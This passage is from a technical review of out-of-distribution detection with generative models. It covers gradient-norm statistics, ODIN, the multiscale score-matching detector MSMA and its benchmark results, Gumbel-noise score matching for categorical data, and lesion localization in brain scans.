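Bergamin and colleagues keep only the diagonal. They average the squared gradient of each parameter over the training data, add 10⁻⁸ to avoid division by zero, and divide by the result. They also compute the unnormalized length ‖g(x)‖, which lets us see the effect of the division. The AUROCs below are for single images, with the in-distribution dataset named first. HVAE is a variational autoencoder with three layers of hidden variables, and PixelCNN++ is a later version of PixelCNN.

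| Model | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, plain length | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, normalized | SVHN vs CIFAR-10, plain length | SVHN vs CIFAR-10, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | 0.79–0.80 | 0.64–0.71 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Glow (Adam optimizer) | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Glow (RMSProp optimizer) | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| HVAE | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.99 |

With SVHN as the training set, the plain gradient length can be far worse than chance, and normalizing it fixes this completely. Normalizing makes detection worse for every model trained on CIFAR-10. It therefore helps only on the easier pair, where the plain likelihood already reached at least 0.98. Still, the normalized length never fell below 0.64 on either pair, which is useful because someone building a detector from in-distribution data alone can't know which case they will face. Bergamin and colleagues suspect that the diagonal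 is a poor approximation for the larger networks that natural images require.

They combined the two tests because the typicality test catches inputs at a mode, which the gradient test misses. For each statistic, they computed a p-value, the share of held-out in-distribution images with a larger value, and summed −2 ln p over both tests. On FashionMNIST against MNIST, one PixelCNN++ scored 0.94 with the combination and 0.88 with the better single test. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the combination beat the better single test for three of five models, reaching 0.87 at best. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, no statistic scored above 0.60, alone or combined.

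With a simpler model, a mixture of 50 Gaussians fitted to CIFAR-10, the likelihood got an AUROC of 0.23 on SVHN and the normalized gradient got 0.35. Both did worse than chance, as the Gaussian calculation above would suggest, though Bergamin and colleagues attribute this to the mixture being a bad model of natural images.

Their appendix also shows that the results can be unstable. Two checkpoints of the same Glow, with nearly equal likelihoods on test data, gave 0.79 and 0.69 for the normalized gradient on SVHN. On CIFAR-10 against CelebA, the method used to shrink the face photographs mattered more than the choice of statistic. Glow's plain likelihood got 0.53 with bilinear interpolation and 0.94 with nearest-neighbour interpolation. Published CelebA numbers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers state the resizing method.

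Dauncey and colleagues instead work layer by layer. The gradients in different layers differ in size by orders of magnitude, so a single length over the whole network mostly reflects a few dominant layers. Within a layer, the diagonal entries of F were on average about five times as large as the others, and they treat F there as a multiple of the identity matrix. Each layer j then contributes one feature, the squared length of its part of the gradient:

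fⱼ(x) = ‖∇ log p(x; θ)‖², with the derivatives taken over layer j only.

The logarithms of these features are close to normally distributed on in-distribution data. The detector fits a separate normal distribution to each logarithm on held-out images and flags inputs with a low joint density. Together, these distributions form an auxiliary density model, a small density model fitted to statistics rather than to images. Because it learns the usual range of each feature, the detector can flag inputs whose gradients are too short as well as too long, which answers part of the objection about modes.

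With a 1,353-layer Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the gradient method detected SVHN images with an AUROC of 0.875, slightly above the typicality test's 0.860 on the same model. The gap was much wider with CelebA as the training set and CIFAR-10 as the out-of-distribution set, 0.946 against 0.773. But with CIFAR-10 as the training set and CelebA as the out-of-distribution set, the method got 0.516, close to chance. With a model trained on small ImageNet pictures, CelebA images generally scored as more normal than ImageNet test images, giving an AUROC of 0.300. Testing batches of five images from the same source raised most of these figures sharply, including CIFAR-10 against CelebA, which rose to 0.953, but batching helps only when anomalies arrive in groups.

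The method did worse on a diffusion model, scoring 0.557 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, compared with 0.901 for typicality. The full likelihood bound takes about a minute per image to compute, so Dauncey and colleagues used only its term for the last and least noisy step of generation. They suggest that the diffusion model's smaller number of layers, 276, may partly explain the difference from Glow.

### ODIN and the softmax gradient

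ODIN also differentiates with respect to the input, which makes it easy to mistake for a method of the same kind. Liang, Li and Srikant introduced it in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017). It takes a trained classifier and divides the logits by a temperature T before the softmax:

Sᵢ(x; T) = exp(fᵢ(x)/T) / Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)/T).

It then moves the image a small step that makes the predicted class ŷ more probable,

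x′ = x + ε sign(∇ log S_ŷ(x; T)),

and accepts the image as in-distribution if the highest softmax probability at x′ exceeds a threshold.

When the temperature T is large, all the probabilities are close to 1/K, and log S_ŷ is approximately −log K plus (f_ŷ − f̄)/T, where f̄ is the mean of the logits. The detector then effectively ranks images by how far the top logit exceeds the mean. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) concludes that temperature scaling generally helps more than the perturbation does.

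The perturbation works because it raises log S_ŷ more for in-distribution images than for out-of-distribution ones. To first order, the increase is ε times the L1 norm of the gradient of log S_ŷ. ODIN thus treats a large gradient as evidence that an image is in-distribution, whereas approximate mass treats it as evidence of the opposite.

The two methods can point in opposite directions because they use different gradients of the same network. At T = 1, ODIN's is

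∇ log p(ŷ | x) = ∇f_ŷ(x) − Σₖ p(k | x) ∇fₖ(x),

and the sum subtracted here is exactly JEM's score. Adding c(x) to every logit changes JEM's density and leaves ODIN's gradient as it was. ODIN measures how strongly the evidence for one class over the others depends on the pixels, and it contains no model of how common such an image is.

ODIN's tuning on out-of-distribution images included a search over 21 values of ε. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) changes this search so that it needs no such images. As Mahmood and colleagues point out, the AUROCs reported for JEM's gradient norm did not beat ODIN's. However, the original ODIN had the advantage of being tuned on out-of-distribution images.

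### A gradient learned indirectly, at one noise level

Glow and JEM learn a function and obtain its gradient as a by-product. A good fit to the function does not guarantee a good gradient. If log p(x) contains an error of 0.01 sin(1000u), where u is one pixel value between 0 and 1, the log-density is off by at most 0.01, which has a negligible effect on any likelihood objective, but the derivative is off by as much as 10. Such errors could explain why the gradient statistics varied so much between models with nearly the same likelihood. Regression on the score would penalize them heavily.

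Zhai and colleagues did train the gradient by regression, but they used a single noise level. The later methods also used only one. JEM trained on images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, and Dauncey and colleagues chose the least noisy term of the diffusion bound after finding that it separated the datasets best. With so little noise, the gradient depends only on the learned density very close to the input. An out-of-distribution image near a small, isolated peak of that density can therefore have a gradient near zero, even if it is far from the in-distribution data.

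Grathwohl and colleagues called score matching a promising research direction. Networks that had learned the score at many noise levels already existed, but the researchers thought it unclear how such a network could be used for applications like OOD detection, since it outputs the derivatives of the log-density and not the density itself. However, approximate mass can be computed from the derivatives alone.

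## Score norms at several noise levels: the MSMA detector

Approximate mass can be computed from the length of the score alone, and a noise-conditional score network (NCSN) outputs the score directly at every noise level it was trained on. In 2020, Mahmood and colleagues combined the two in a detector called Multiscale Score Matching Analysis (MSMA). It measures the length of the score at ten noise levels and learns which combinations of the ten lengths are normal for in-distribution data.

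### The algorithm

1. Train an NCSN on the in-distribution images, using Song and Ermon's ten noise levels from σ₁ = 1 down to σ₁₀ = 0.01.
2. Run every training image through the network once per level and record the ten scaled score norms, u(x) = ( σ₁‖s(x, σ₁)‖, …, σ₁₀‖s(x, σ₁₀)‖ ).
3. Fit an auxiliary density model to these vectors.
4. For a test image, compute u(x) and flag the image if the auxiliary model finds the vector too improbable.

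Mahmood and colleagues trained each network for 200,000 steps, with the same settings for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They tried three auxiliary models. The first is a Gaussian mixture with 2 to 20 components, the number chosen by cross-validation, and its detection statistic is the negative log-density of u(x). The second is a normalizing flow, which gives the same kind of statistic. Flows fail on CIFAR-10 images, but this one models only 10 numbers rather than 3,072. The third stores all the training vectors and measures the distance from u(x) to the five nearest.

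Approximate mass flags an input only when its score norm is large. MSMA computes the norm at ten noise levels and fits an auxiliary model to the norms of in-distribution images, so it can also flag an input whose norms are unusually small. This could matter for SVHN if its images vary less than CIFAR-10 images and therefore have smaller score norms.

All three auxiliary models learn from the same images as the score network, so they don't need a separate sample. But if the network had partly memorized its training images, the score norms of those images would differ from those of new in-distribution images, and the detector would flag the new ones as OOD. The published results compare unseen in-distribution images with OOD ones, so they already reflect any resulting drop in performance.

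### Clean inputs

The network s(x, σ) takes the noise level as a separate input, so a detector can either add noise of that strength to the test image or leave the image clean and just give the network the level. Mahmood and colleagues appear to leave it clean. Their formulas apply the network to the samples directly, and they don't describe adding noise to a test image. In the method's official code repository, *Multiscale Score Matching Analysis*, ahsanMah tells users to compute the norms by iterating over the test set and doesn't mention noise in that step either. *Localizing Anomalies via Multiscale Score Matching Analysis* (Mahmood, Oliva and Styner, 2024) restates the method in the same way.

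With a clean input the statistic involves no randomness. The choice also changes the size of the background against which an outlier has to stand out. Suppose that the data are Gaussian with standard deviation τ along some direction. That direction contributes, on average,

- σ²τ²/(σ² + τ²)² to the squared scaled norm of a clean in-distribution input,
- σ²/(σ² + τ²) to that of a noised one.

The clean and noised contributions are nearly equal in directions much wider than the noise. In directions much narrower than the noise, the clean contribution shrinks towards zero and the noised one approaches 1.

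Images probably have thousands of such narrow directions. Suppose there are 3,000, each with τ = 0.001, and an outlier is off by 0.55 in total along them. At σ = 0.1, these directions contribute about 0.3 to the squared norm of a clean in-distribution input and about 30 to that of the clean outlier. After noise is added, they contribute 3,000 ± 77 for the in-distribution input and about 3,030 for the outlier. A detector that scores clean inputs separates the two easily, while one that scores noised inputs would need to average over many draws of noise.

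This calculation uses the true score, but a network's output on a clean image is partly an extrapolation when the declared σ is large. The auxiliary model partly compensates for this because it learns whatever lengths the network returns for clean training images. Those lengths only need to be consistent across in-distribution images and different for OOD ones, even if they don't match the true score.

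### Two widths and two noise levels

Mahmood and colleagues began with a single noise level. They trained a network on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, and plotted the score norms at σ = 0.01, where the learned score should be closest to that of the original data. CIFAR-10 images had large norms, as hoped, but MNIST's handwritten digits had about the same norms as the clothing.

A two-dimensional Gaussian shows one way in which a single level can fail. Let the data be centred on the origin, with variance 1 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second, so that they form a long thin ellipse. Let A = (5, 0) and B = (0, 0.5) be two outliers. Each lies five standard deviations from the centre along its own axis, so the density is the same at both. Gaussian noise adds σ² to each variance, and the scaled score norm at a point x becomes

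σ √( x₁²/(1 + σ²)² + x₂²/(0.01 + σ²)² ).

| Noise level | Outlier A | Outlier B | In-distribution points (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| σ = 1 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

At σ = 0.01, only B stands out. A has a smaller score norm than a typical in-distribution point because the log-density slopes gently along the wide axis, even five standard deviations out. At σ = 1, only A stands out, because the noise is ten times as wide as the ellipse's short axis and hides B's displacement.

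The general rule is simple for Gaussians. Along a direction in which the data have standard deviation τ, a deviation of z standard deviations contributes a length of

z · στ/(σ² + τ²).

The factor after z peaks at ½ when σ = τ and falls off on both sides. The score norm at each noise level therefore mainly reflects deviations along directions where the data's spread is about σ.

In this example, one well-chosen noise level is enough because there are only two widths. At σ ≈ 0.32, both outliers have a norm of 1.44, against 0.41 for in-distribution points. With a third axis of standard deviation 0.01, no single level is enough. The best compromise is σ = 0.1, where a five-standard-deviation outlier along the widest or narrowest axis has a norm of 0.50, against 0.52 for in-distribution points. Natural images have a large range of widths, because they vary a great deal in the brightness of large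 areas and very little in some fine details. Mahmood and colleagues also note in their 2024 paper that it's hard to know in advance which level suits the outliers one will encounter.

*When Scores Learn Geometry* analyses the score as σ goes to zero, for data lying on a low-dimensional surface. In this limit, the score's information about where the surface lies is stronger than its information about how the data spread over it, by a factor of order 1/σ². A detector that used only the lowest level, σ = 0.01, would therefore mostly check whether an input lies on the surface. B fails this check because it is off the ellipse's long axis, while A passes because it has only moved along the axis.

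Ten norms still leave out a lot, because each records only the score's length and discards its direction. Suppose 300 directions share the same width τ. At σ = τ, their contribution to the squared norm is a quarter of the sum of 300 squared standard normal variables, and the standard deviation of this contribution is about 6.1. An input that deviates by five standard deviations in one of these directions and is ordinary in the others adds about 6.25. That is roughly one standard deviation of the contribution, so the detector would probably miss the input. MSMA should do best on inputs that deviate slightly in very many directions at once, and worst on inputs that deviate greatly in a few.

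### A local mode far from the data

Mahmood and colleagues use a one-dimensional mixture to give a different argument for wide noise. Most of the probability lies around x = 10, the density is low around x = 30, and there is a small local mode around x = 50. They want the detector to flag the regions around x = 30 and x = 50.

Without noise, a point at the top of the local mode has a score of zero, since the density is flat there. Noise of σ = 0.1 is enough to give the points around x = 30 large score norms, but it leaves the local mode unchanged. At σ = 10, the local mode has smoothed out into a nearly flat stretch, and its points still have small score norms. At σ = 20, the blurred main mode reaches x = 50, and the score there has a large norm and points towards the inliers.

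For example, if one Gaussian centred on 10 has 99% of the probability and another centred on 50 has 1%, both with standard deviation 3, the exact scaled score norms are as follows.

| Noise level | x = 30 | x = 50 | Points of the main mode (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| σ = 10 | 1.80 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| σ = 20 | 0.96 | 1.83 | 0.15 |

At the two lower levels, the centre of the local mode looks more normal than an ordinary inlier. The change comes when the main mode's blurred density exceeds the local mode's at x = 50. For two modes a distance D apart, with weights w₁ > w₂ and the same standard deviation τ, that happens when

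σ² + τ² > D² / (2 ln(w₁/w₂)),

which here gives σ of about 13.

In Mahmood and colleagues' mixture, the norms of the low-density outliers overlap with those of the inliers at the widest noise level, σ = 20. They conclude that no single wide level works for every outlier and that a detector needs a range of levels. The numerical version above doesn't reproduce that overlap. At x = 30 the norm is about 6.5 times the inliers' norm at all three levels, because the main mode has only one width. The two-variance Gaussian is therefore a better example of why to use several levels.

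It's also debatable whether the local mode is OOD at all. It is part of the data distribution, so by the strict definition a sample from it is in-distribution, though rare. The argument fits data cleaning better, where the goal is to find a few foreign items in the training set. CIFAR-10 has no cluster of house numbers, so SVHN images could be near a local mode only if the network's extrapolation produced a spurious one.

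### Scores and the weights of separate clusters

As Song and Ermon's mixture showed, the noise-free score ignores the weights of clusters that do not overlap. Wenliang and Kanagawa (2020), in *Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing proportions*, studied this insensitivity with a mixture of two Gaussians centred on −μ and μ, with weights π and 1 − π and the same standard deviation τ. The score of any mixture is an average of its components' scores,

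s(x) = Σₖ P(k | x) sₖ(x),

where P(k | x) is the probability that a point found at x came from component k. The mixture's weights affect the score only through P(k | x). If the components are far apart, this probability is almost exactly 0 or 1 nearly everywhere, whatever the weights. For the two Gaussians, it passes through one half at

x = (τ²/2μ) ln( π/(1 − π) ).

With μ = 5 and τ = 1, changing the weights from equal to 999:1 moves this crossover from 0 to 0.69. The score changes noticeably only around there, where hardly any data fall.

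Wenliang and Kanagawa prove that the score at any x other than 0 approaches that of the nearer component as μ/τ² grows. The score matching loss between two mixtures that differ only in their weights therefore tends to zero. The loss can also be close to zero when the model has a component that the data lack. In one of their examples, the data come from a single Gaussian, the model places 99.9% of its probability in another Gaussian where there are no data, and the loss is 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. *Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) had already described the problem and suggested working around it by splitting the data into clusters, fitting a model to each, and weighting the models by the number of samples in each cluster.

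Noise also helps because it spreads out each cluster's probability, making the clusters overlap without changing their weights. Wenliang and Kanagawa contrast this with annealing, which flattens a density by raising it to a power below 1 and changes how much probability each cluster holds. *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version for two-component mixtures. It compares weight estimates from imperfect scores at a noise level where the components overlap with estimates from imperfect noise-free scores. Under the paper's conditions, the lowest achievable worst-case squared error with noise is at most half of that without noise.

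But the noise has to be wide enough relative to the distance between the clusters. *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression* (2026) proves that, for data that follow a mixture of linear relationships, the training signal about the weights disappears at any fixed noise level as the components move apart. *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) adds that averaging the loss over many noise levels may not solve the problem, because the components remain separate at some of those levels.

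MSMA's highest noise level is σ = 1, and the formula for the local mode gives a rough estimate of how far that reaches. Suppose a tight cluster of images holds a millionth of the data and lies at a distance of 5.5 from everything else, a difference of 0.1 per colour value. The rest of the data outweigh the cluster at its centre only when σ is slightly above 1. For a cluster twice as far away, σ would have to exceed 2. By this estimate, MSMA needs wider noise than it uses on images, at least for clusters that differ clearly from the rest.

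### Results on CIFAR-10, SVHN and FashionMNIST

With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset, Glow and diffusion models assign higher likelihoods to SVHN images than to CIFAR-10 images, but MSMA ranks the two datasets correctly with all three auxiliary models. The table gives AUROCs, with the in-distribution dataset listed first. The false positive rate at 95% true positive rate is in brackets where Mahmood and colleagues report it.

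| Auxiliary model | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | FashionMNIST vs MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 0.955 (11.4%) | 0.976 (8.6%) | 0.83 |
| Normalizing flow | 0.967 (8.6%) | 0.970 (10.4%) | 0.82 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.991 (4.1%) | 0.976 (8.5%) | 0.69 |

For comparison, JEM's gradient norm reached 0.83 on the first pair. The best earlier unsupervised result that Mahmood and colleagues cite is 0.930, from a detector that divides the likelihood under one model by the likelihood under a second model of general background statistics. Unlike the plain likelihood, MSMA also works in both directions with the same settings.

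MSMA did much less well at separating FashionMNIST from MNIST, although this pair had motivated the use of several noise levels. A two-dimensional map of the ten norms had shown the two datasets separating better than they did with the norm at σ = 0.01 alone. MSMA's AUROC of about 0.83 beats the plain likelihood (0.089) and ODIN (0.752), but is below the 0.994 published for the tuned likelihood-ratio detector. Mahmood and colleagues could not reproduce that figure with the published code. They left MSMA's settings at the defaults chosen for colour images, and suggest that tuning might help.

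The nearest-neighbour model was the best of the three on CIFAR-10 against SVHN but clearly the worst on FashionMNIST against MNIST. Someone with only in-distribution data has no obvious way to choose among the three models, so 0.991 is better read as the top of a range from 0.955 to 0.991.

The missing test is a near-OOD one. Mahmood and colleagues do not report CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

### The resized test sets

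The paper's most impressive results come from three datasets of photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. TinyImageNet is a 200-class subset of ImageNet, LSUN contains scenes such as bedrooms and kitchens, and iSUN is a sample from another collection of scenes. Mahmood and colleagues used the versions released with ODIN. The AUROCs below are for CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data.

| OOD set (resized) | MSMA, mixture or flow | MSMA, nearest neighbours | ODIN |
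|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.985 |
| LSUN | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| iSUN | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.988 |

The mixture and the flow also had a false positive rate of 0.0% on all three sets. ODIN's rate was between 3.8% and 7.5%, even though ODIN was tuned on OOD samples.

These results are suspicious next to the SVHN result. MSMA with a Gaussian mixture accepted 11.4% of the SVHN images and none of the TinyImageNet images. TinyImageNet consists of photographs of animals and objects, like CIFAR-10, while SVHN consists of digits from house numbers, so a detector that responded to unfamiliar content should reject SVHN more easily.

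In *CSI*, Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) found a likely reason. The published resized versions of LSUN and ImageNet contain artefacts from an incorrect resizing procedure, and simple statistics of the input are enough to detect them. The team produced corrected versions of both sets and tested several detectors, all trained on unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, on the old and new files. Their own detector, CSI, learns to tell images apart from one another and from rotated copies. Rot learns to predict how far an image has been rotated, and GOAD learns to recognize which transformation an image has undergone.

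| Detector | LSUN, original files | LSUN, corrected | ImageNet, original files | ImageNet, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | 0.975 | 0.903 | 0.976 | 0.933 |
| Rot | 0.892 | 0.777 | 0.905 | 0.832 |
| GOAD | 0.893 | 0.788 | 0.918 | 0.833 |

Every detector lost between 0.04 and 0.12. None of them is designed to measure fine pixel statistics, which is almost exactly what a score network does at low noise levels. If the faulty resizing left abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, as skipping the usual smoothing does, a denoiser at σ = 0.01 would remove them as noise, and the score would be large across the whole image. Glow's results on CelebA depended heavily on how the photographs were shrunk, so such effects can be large.

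The perfect scores on LSUN and TinyImageNet are therefore not evidence that MSMA detects foreign content. They do show that it is extremely sensitive to small changes in image processing, which may be useful for data cleaning or fault detection but a nuisance elsewhere. Mahmood and colleagues report no results on the corrected sets, so we don't know how far MSMA's scores would drop. The comparison with ODIN may also show only that MSMA detects the artefacts more reliably.

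The artefacts do not explain all of the results, because MSMA with a Gaussian mixture also scored 1.000 on 32 × 32 crops of TinyImageNet and LSUN, which were not resized. But a small crop of a large photograph often shows only a smooth piece of wall or sky, whereas a CIFAR-10 image fits a whole object into the same number of pixels. MSMA may therefore have detected the crops partly by their amount of fine detail. Tack and colleagues make no claim about iSUN, though its files come from the same source.

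### How many levels, and how wide

Mahmood and colleagues varied the number of noise levels and the highest level, keeping the lowest at σ = 0.01. They trained a new network on CIFAR-10 for each setting and measured the AUROC on all the resized and cropped sets combined (48,925 images). To save memory, they halved the batch size, which lowered all the results somewhat.

The MSMA paper tested 1, 3, 10, 15 and 20 noise levels, with the highest fixed at σ = 1. Performance was best near ten levels and changed little beyond that. Three levels were too few, as was a single level at σ = 1.

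The Gaussian rule predicts something similar. With ten levels, neighbouring levels differ by a factor of about 1.7, so every width between 0.01 and 1 is close to one of them. The response never falls below 97% of its maximum, and adding more levels would barely increase it. With three levels, σ = 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the response to a width halfway between two of them falls to 57% of the maximum, which is a real loss but perhaps a smaller one than one might expect.

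With ten levels, they also tried 0.5, 1, 2 and 10 as the highest noise level. The default of 1 did best, and larger values did worse to varying degrees. They attribute this to pixel values lying between 0 and 1, which makes σ = 1 already a lot of noise. The result fits poorly with the local-mode argument, which favours wider noise for images. The wider spacing between levels is unlikely to have caused the drop, because ten levels between 0.01 and 10 still keep the Gaussian response above 90% of its maximum. The simplest explanation is that these test images were not in local modes and that the score norms at the highest noise levels carried little information.

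All these comparisons used the test sets with the artefacts, so they measure which settings best detect differences in resizing and cropping. The results may not carry over to OOD inputs that differ only in content. Mahmood and colleagues used Song and Ermon's default settings, without tuning, in all the main experiments, so these comparisons did not affect their choice.

### Brain scans by age

The original aim was to find atypical brain development, and the paper includes a first step towards it. The in-distribution data are magnetic resonance images from 3,500 children aged 9 to 11 in a large American study of the general population. Mahmood and colleagues took three horizontal slices near the middle of each brain and shrank them to 90 × 110 pixels, which gave about 10,000 slices for training and 1,000 for testing. The OOD data are scans of children aged 1, 2, 4 and 6, with 500 for each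 age.

The brain changes in size, contrast and structure as it matures, so the older groups should be harder to distinguish from the in-distribution data, and the AUROCs do fall with age.

| Age in years | MSMA, Gaussian mixture | MSMA, nearest neighbours | Classifier trained on one-year-olds | f-AnoGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.724 |
| 2 | 0.997 | 0.989 | 0.648 | 0.906 |
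| 4 | 0.961 | 0.957 | 0.800 | 0.879 |
| 6 | 0.950 | 0.916 | 0.815 | 0.746 |

The classifier in the table learned to separate the in-distribution scans from those of one-year-olds perfectly, but it generalized poorly. It scored only 0.648 on two-year-olds, who look more like its OOD examples than the four- and six-year-olds do. This illustrates why a detector shouldn't depend on examples of one kind of anomaly. F-AnoGAN, an anomaly detector popular in medical imaging, is built on a generative adversarial network, in which a generator is trained to fool a second network.

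An AUROC of 0.950 still leaves many errors. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the in-distribution slices, the Gaussian mixture also accepted 30.5% of the slices from six-year-olds and 23.7% of those from four-year-olds. It accepted fewer than 1% of those from one- and two-year-olds.

The design confounds age with study. All the in-distribution scans came from one study and all the younger children's scans from another, so differences in scanners or settings could have helped the detector, as the resizing artefacts probably did. But the four younger groups came from the same study, so those differences cannot easily explain the decline from 0.999 to 0.950, which is evidence that MSMA responds to maturation. It is impossible to tell how much of the remaining 0.950 is due to the equipment without scans of older children from the second study.

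## Score matching on tabular data, brain scans, video and adversarial inputs

MSMA keeps only the length of the score at each noise level, and its network works only on inputs to which Gaussian noise can be added. Four papers from 2023 and 2024 changed one or both of these features to handle tables of categories, lesions in brain scans, unusual events in video, and images altered to fool a classifier.

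### Noise for categories

A categorical variable, such as a person's occupation, takes one of K values that have no order and no distances between them, so its log-probability has no gradient. Most detectors code the category as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the category's position and 0 elsewhere, and treat the K entries as ordinary numbers. *Anomaly Detection via Gumbel Noise Score Matching* (Mahmood, Oliva and Styner, 2023) introduced a method, GNSM, that instead replaces the Gaussian noise with noise designed for categories.

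It builds on a way of drawing random categories. Give each category k a positive weight αₖ, draw independent numbers Gₖ = −log(−log U) with U uniform between 0 and 1, and pick the category with the largest log αₖ + Gₖ. Each category then wins with probability proportional to its weight. The numbers Gₖ follow the Gumbel distribution. Picking the largest entry is a jump with no useful derivative, so a continuous version replaces it with a softmax at temperature T. In logarithms, the result is

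x̃ₖ = (log αₖ + Gₖ)/T − log Σᵢ exp((log αᵢ + Gᵢ)/T).

The values exp(x̃ₖ) are positive and add up to 1. When T is small, one value is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0, and when T is large, the values are almost equal. To add noise to a category, GNSM sets α to the one-hot vector plus a small constant δ, which avoids taking the logarithm of zero.

Vincent's derivation of denoising score matching holds for any noise whose log-density is differentiable. Only the regression target changes, to

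∂ log p(x̃ | α)/∂x̃ⱼ = −T + TK softmax(log α − Tx̃)ⱼ.

By the definition of x̃, log αₖ − Tx̃ₖ equals −Gₖ plus a number that is the same for every k, and the softmax ignores such a number. The softmax in the target is therefore softmax(−G), which depends only on the noise. The network outputs an estimate ŵ of it, and the loss for one variable is

T²K² E‖ŵ(x̃, T) − softmax(−G)‖².

So the network learns to predict the noise, as a diffusion model does. The full loss sums over all the categorical columns and 20 temperatures between 2 and 20, while any continuous columns use the usual Gaussian loss. Detection then follows MSMA by fitting a Gaussian mixture to the 20 squared score norms.

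The temperatures are not equivalent to Gaussian noise levels, though. Wider Gaussian noise makes separate clusters overlap, while a higher temperature removes no further information about the category. Raising T divides log α and G by the same number, and a network that receives T as an input can undo the division. The exact scores at all temperatures therefore come from a single function g, with s(x̃, T) = T g(Tx̃).

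If δ is small, the noise hardly hides the category at any temperature. With two categories and δ = 0.01, the original category has the largest entry 99% of the time. A network that computed the score exactly could infer each column's category from that column alone, and its score norm would be nearly the same for a common category as for a rare one. GNSM may therefore work partly because the trained network is less accurate on unfamiliar combinations of categories.

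Mahmood and colleagues tested it on seven public datasets, training on 80% of the normal rows. The metric is average precision, which averages the share of true anomalies among the flagged rows over all thresholds. For a random ranking, it roughly equals the share of anomalies in the test set. The results below are means over five runs. Isolation forest counts how many random splits it takes to isolate a row, ECOD uses the tail probabilities of each column, and Deep SVDD trains a network to map normal data into a small sphere.

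| Dataset | Share of anomalies | Isolation forest | ECOD | Deep SVDD | GNSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 0.56 | 0.632 | 0.665 | 0.672 | 0.656 |
| Census | 0.40 | 0.406 | 0.410 | 0.412 | 0.478 |
| Chess | 0.01 | 0.023 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| CMC | 0.17 | 0.227 | 0.238 | 0.220 | 0.259 |
| Probe | 0.41 | 0.930 | 0.954 | 0.892 | 0.975 |
| Solar | 0.30 | 0.680 | 0.722 | 0.512 | 0.633 |
| U2R | 0.04 | 0.527 | 0.678 | 0.712 | 0.824 |

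GNSM has the highest mean on four datasets, but on CMC its lead is much smaller than its standard deviation between runs (0.099). On Census, the other detectors are close to chance and GNSM is only a little above it. GNSM wins most convincingly on Probe and U2R, and clearly loses on Solar to ECOD, which has no settings to tune. GNSM takes up to a day to train, while the simplest methods take seconds.

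The table shows that score norms can work on categorical data, but we can't tell from it whether the Gumbel noise was needed, because none of the baselines is a score network trained with Gaussian noise on the same one-hot vectors.

A second experiment used segmentation masks, which assign every pixel of a photograph to a class. Mahmood and colleagues trained GNSM on pairs of photographs and correct masks, then ranked 1,449 masks predicted by another network. Among the 50 most anomalous, GNSM's detection statistic correlated strongly with the actual errors in the masks, while Deep SVDD's correlated poorly or in the wrong direction. Many of these 50 masks labelled most of the photograph as background, a fairly easy failure to spot.

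### Finding lesions in a brain scan

MSMA doesn't show doctors which part of a brain scan is unusual, because each norm adds up the squared score over the whole scan. The sum also hides small lesions, just as it hides a large deviation in one direction among hundreds of ordinary ones. If a scan has 1,000 patches that contribute roughly independently to the squared norm, a lesion inside one patch stands out about 32 times (√1,000) less clearly in the total than in its own patch.

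In their 2024 paper on localization, Mahmood and colleagues therefore kept the norms separate for each patch. The score has the same shape as the scan, so this needs no change to the network. They call the method Spatial-MSMA:

1. Compute the score of the whole scan at each noise level.
2. Cut the score arrays into patches and compute the norm of each patch at each level.
3. For the patch at position q, estimate the density p(u_q | q, h(x)), where u_q is the vector of norms and h(x) is a summary of the whole scan.
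4. Use the negative log-density of each patch as its value in a map of the brain.

All patches share a single normalizing flow as the auxiliary density model. The flow receives each patch's position as a fixed code of sine and cosine waves, so it can learn that a norm common at the edge of the brain is unusual in the middle. The summary h(x), which comes from a convolutional network trained together with the flow, is included because distant patches can depend on each other. In a photograph of a face, for example, a brown right eye is normal, but not if the left eye is black.

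The data were scans of 1,650 children from two studies, with two types of magnetic resonance image for each child. To keep the reference group typical, the researchers excluded children with high scores on a checklist of behavioural problems. They used 1,320 scans for training, 165 for validation and 165 for testing, and added artificial lesions to the test scans with a simulator. Adding lesions avoids the problem of the earlier age experiment, in which the in-distribution and OOD scans came from different studies. The largest noise level was 545, close to the largest distances between training scans. The original MSMA had a largest noise level of 1, though on a different scale of pixel values.

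The comparison included an autoencoder and two methods that use the same diffusion model to produce a lesion-free version of the scan. Inpainting fills in masked regions, and restoration adds noise to the whole scan and removes it again. GradCAM-MSMA uses the gradients of the ordinary whole-scan MSMA statistic to find the voxels (three-dimensional pixels) that contributed most to it.

| Method | Lesions found | Flagged regions that contain a lesion | Mean surface distance |
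|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.44 | 0.19 | 3.63 |
| Inpainting | 0.63 | 0.50 | 3.71 |
| Restoration | 0.68 | 0.17 | 2.68 |
| GradCAM-MSMA | 0.43 | 0.16 | 3.75 |
| Spatial-MSMA | 0.83 | 0.96 | 2.10 |

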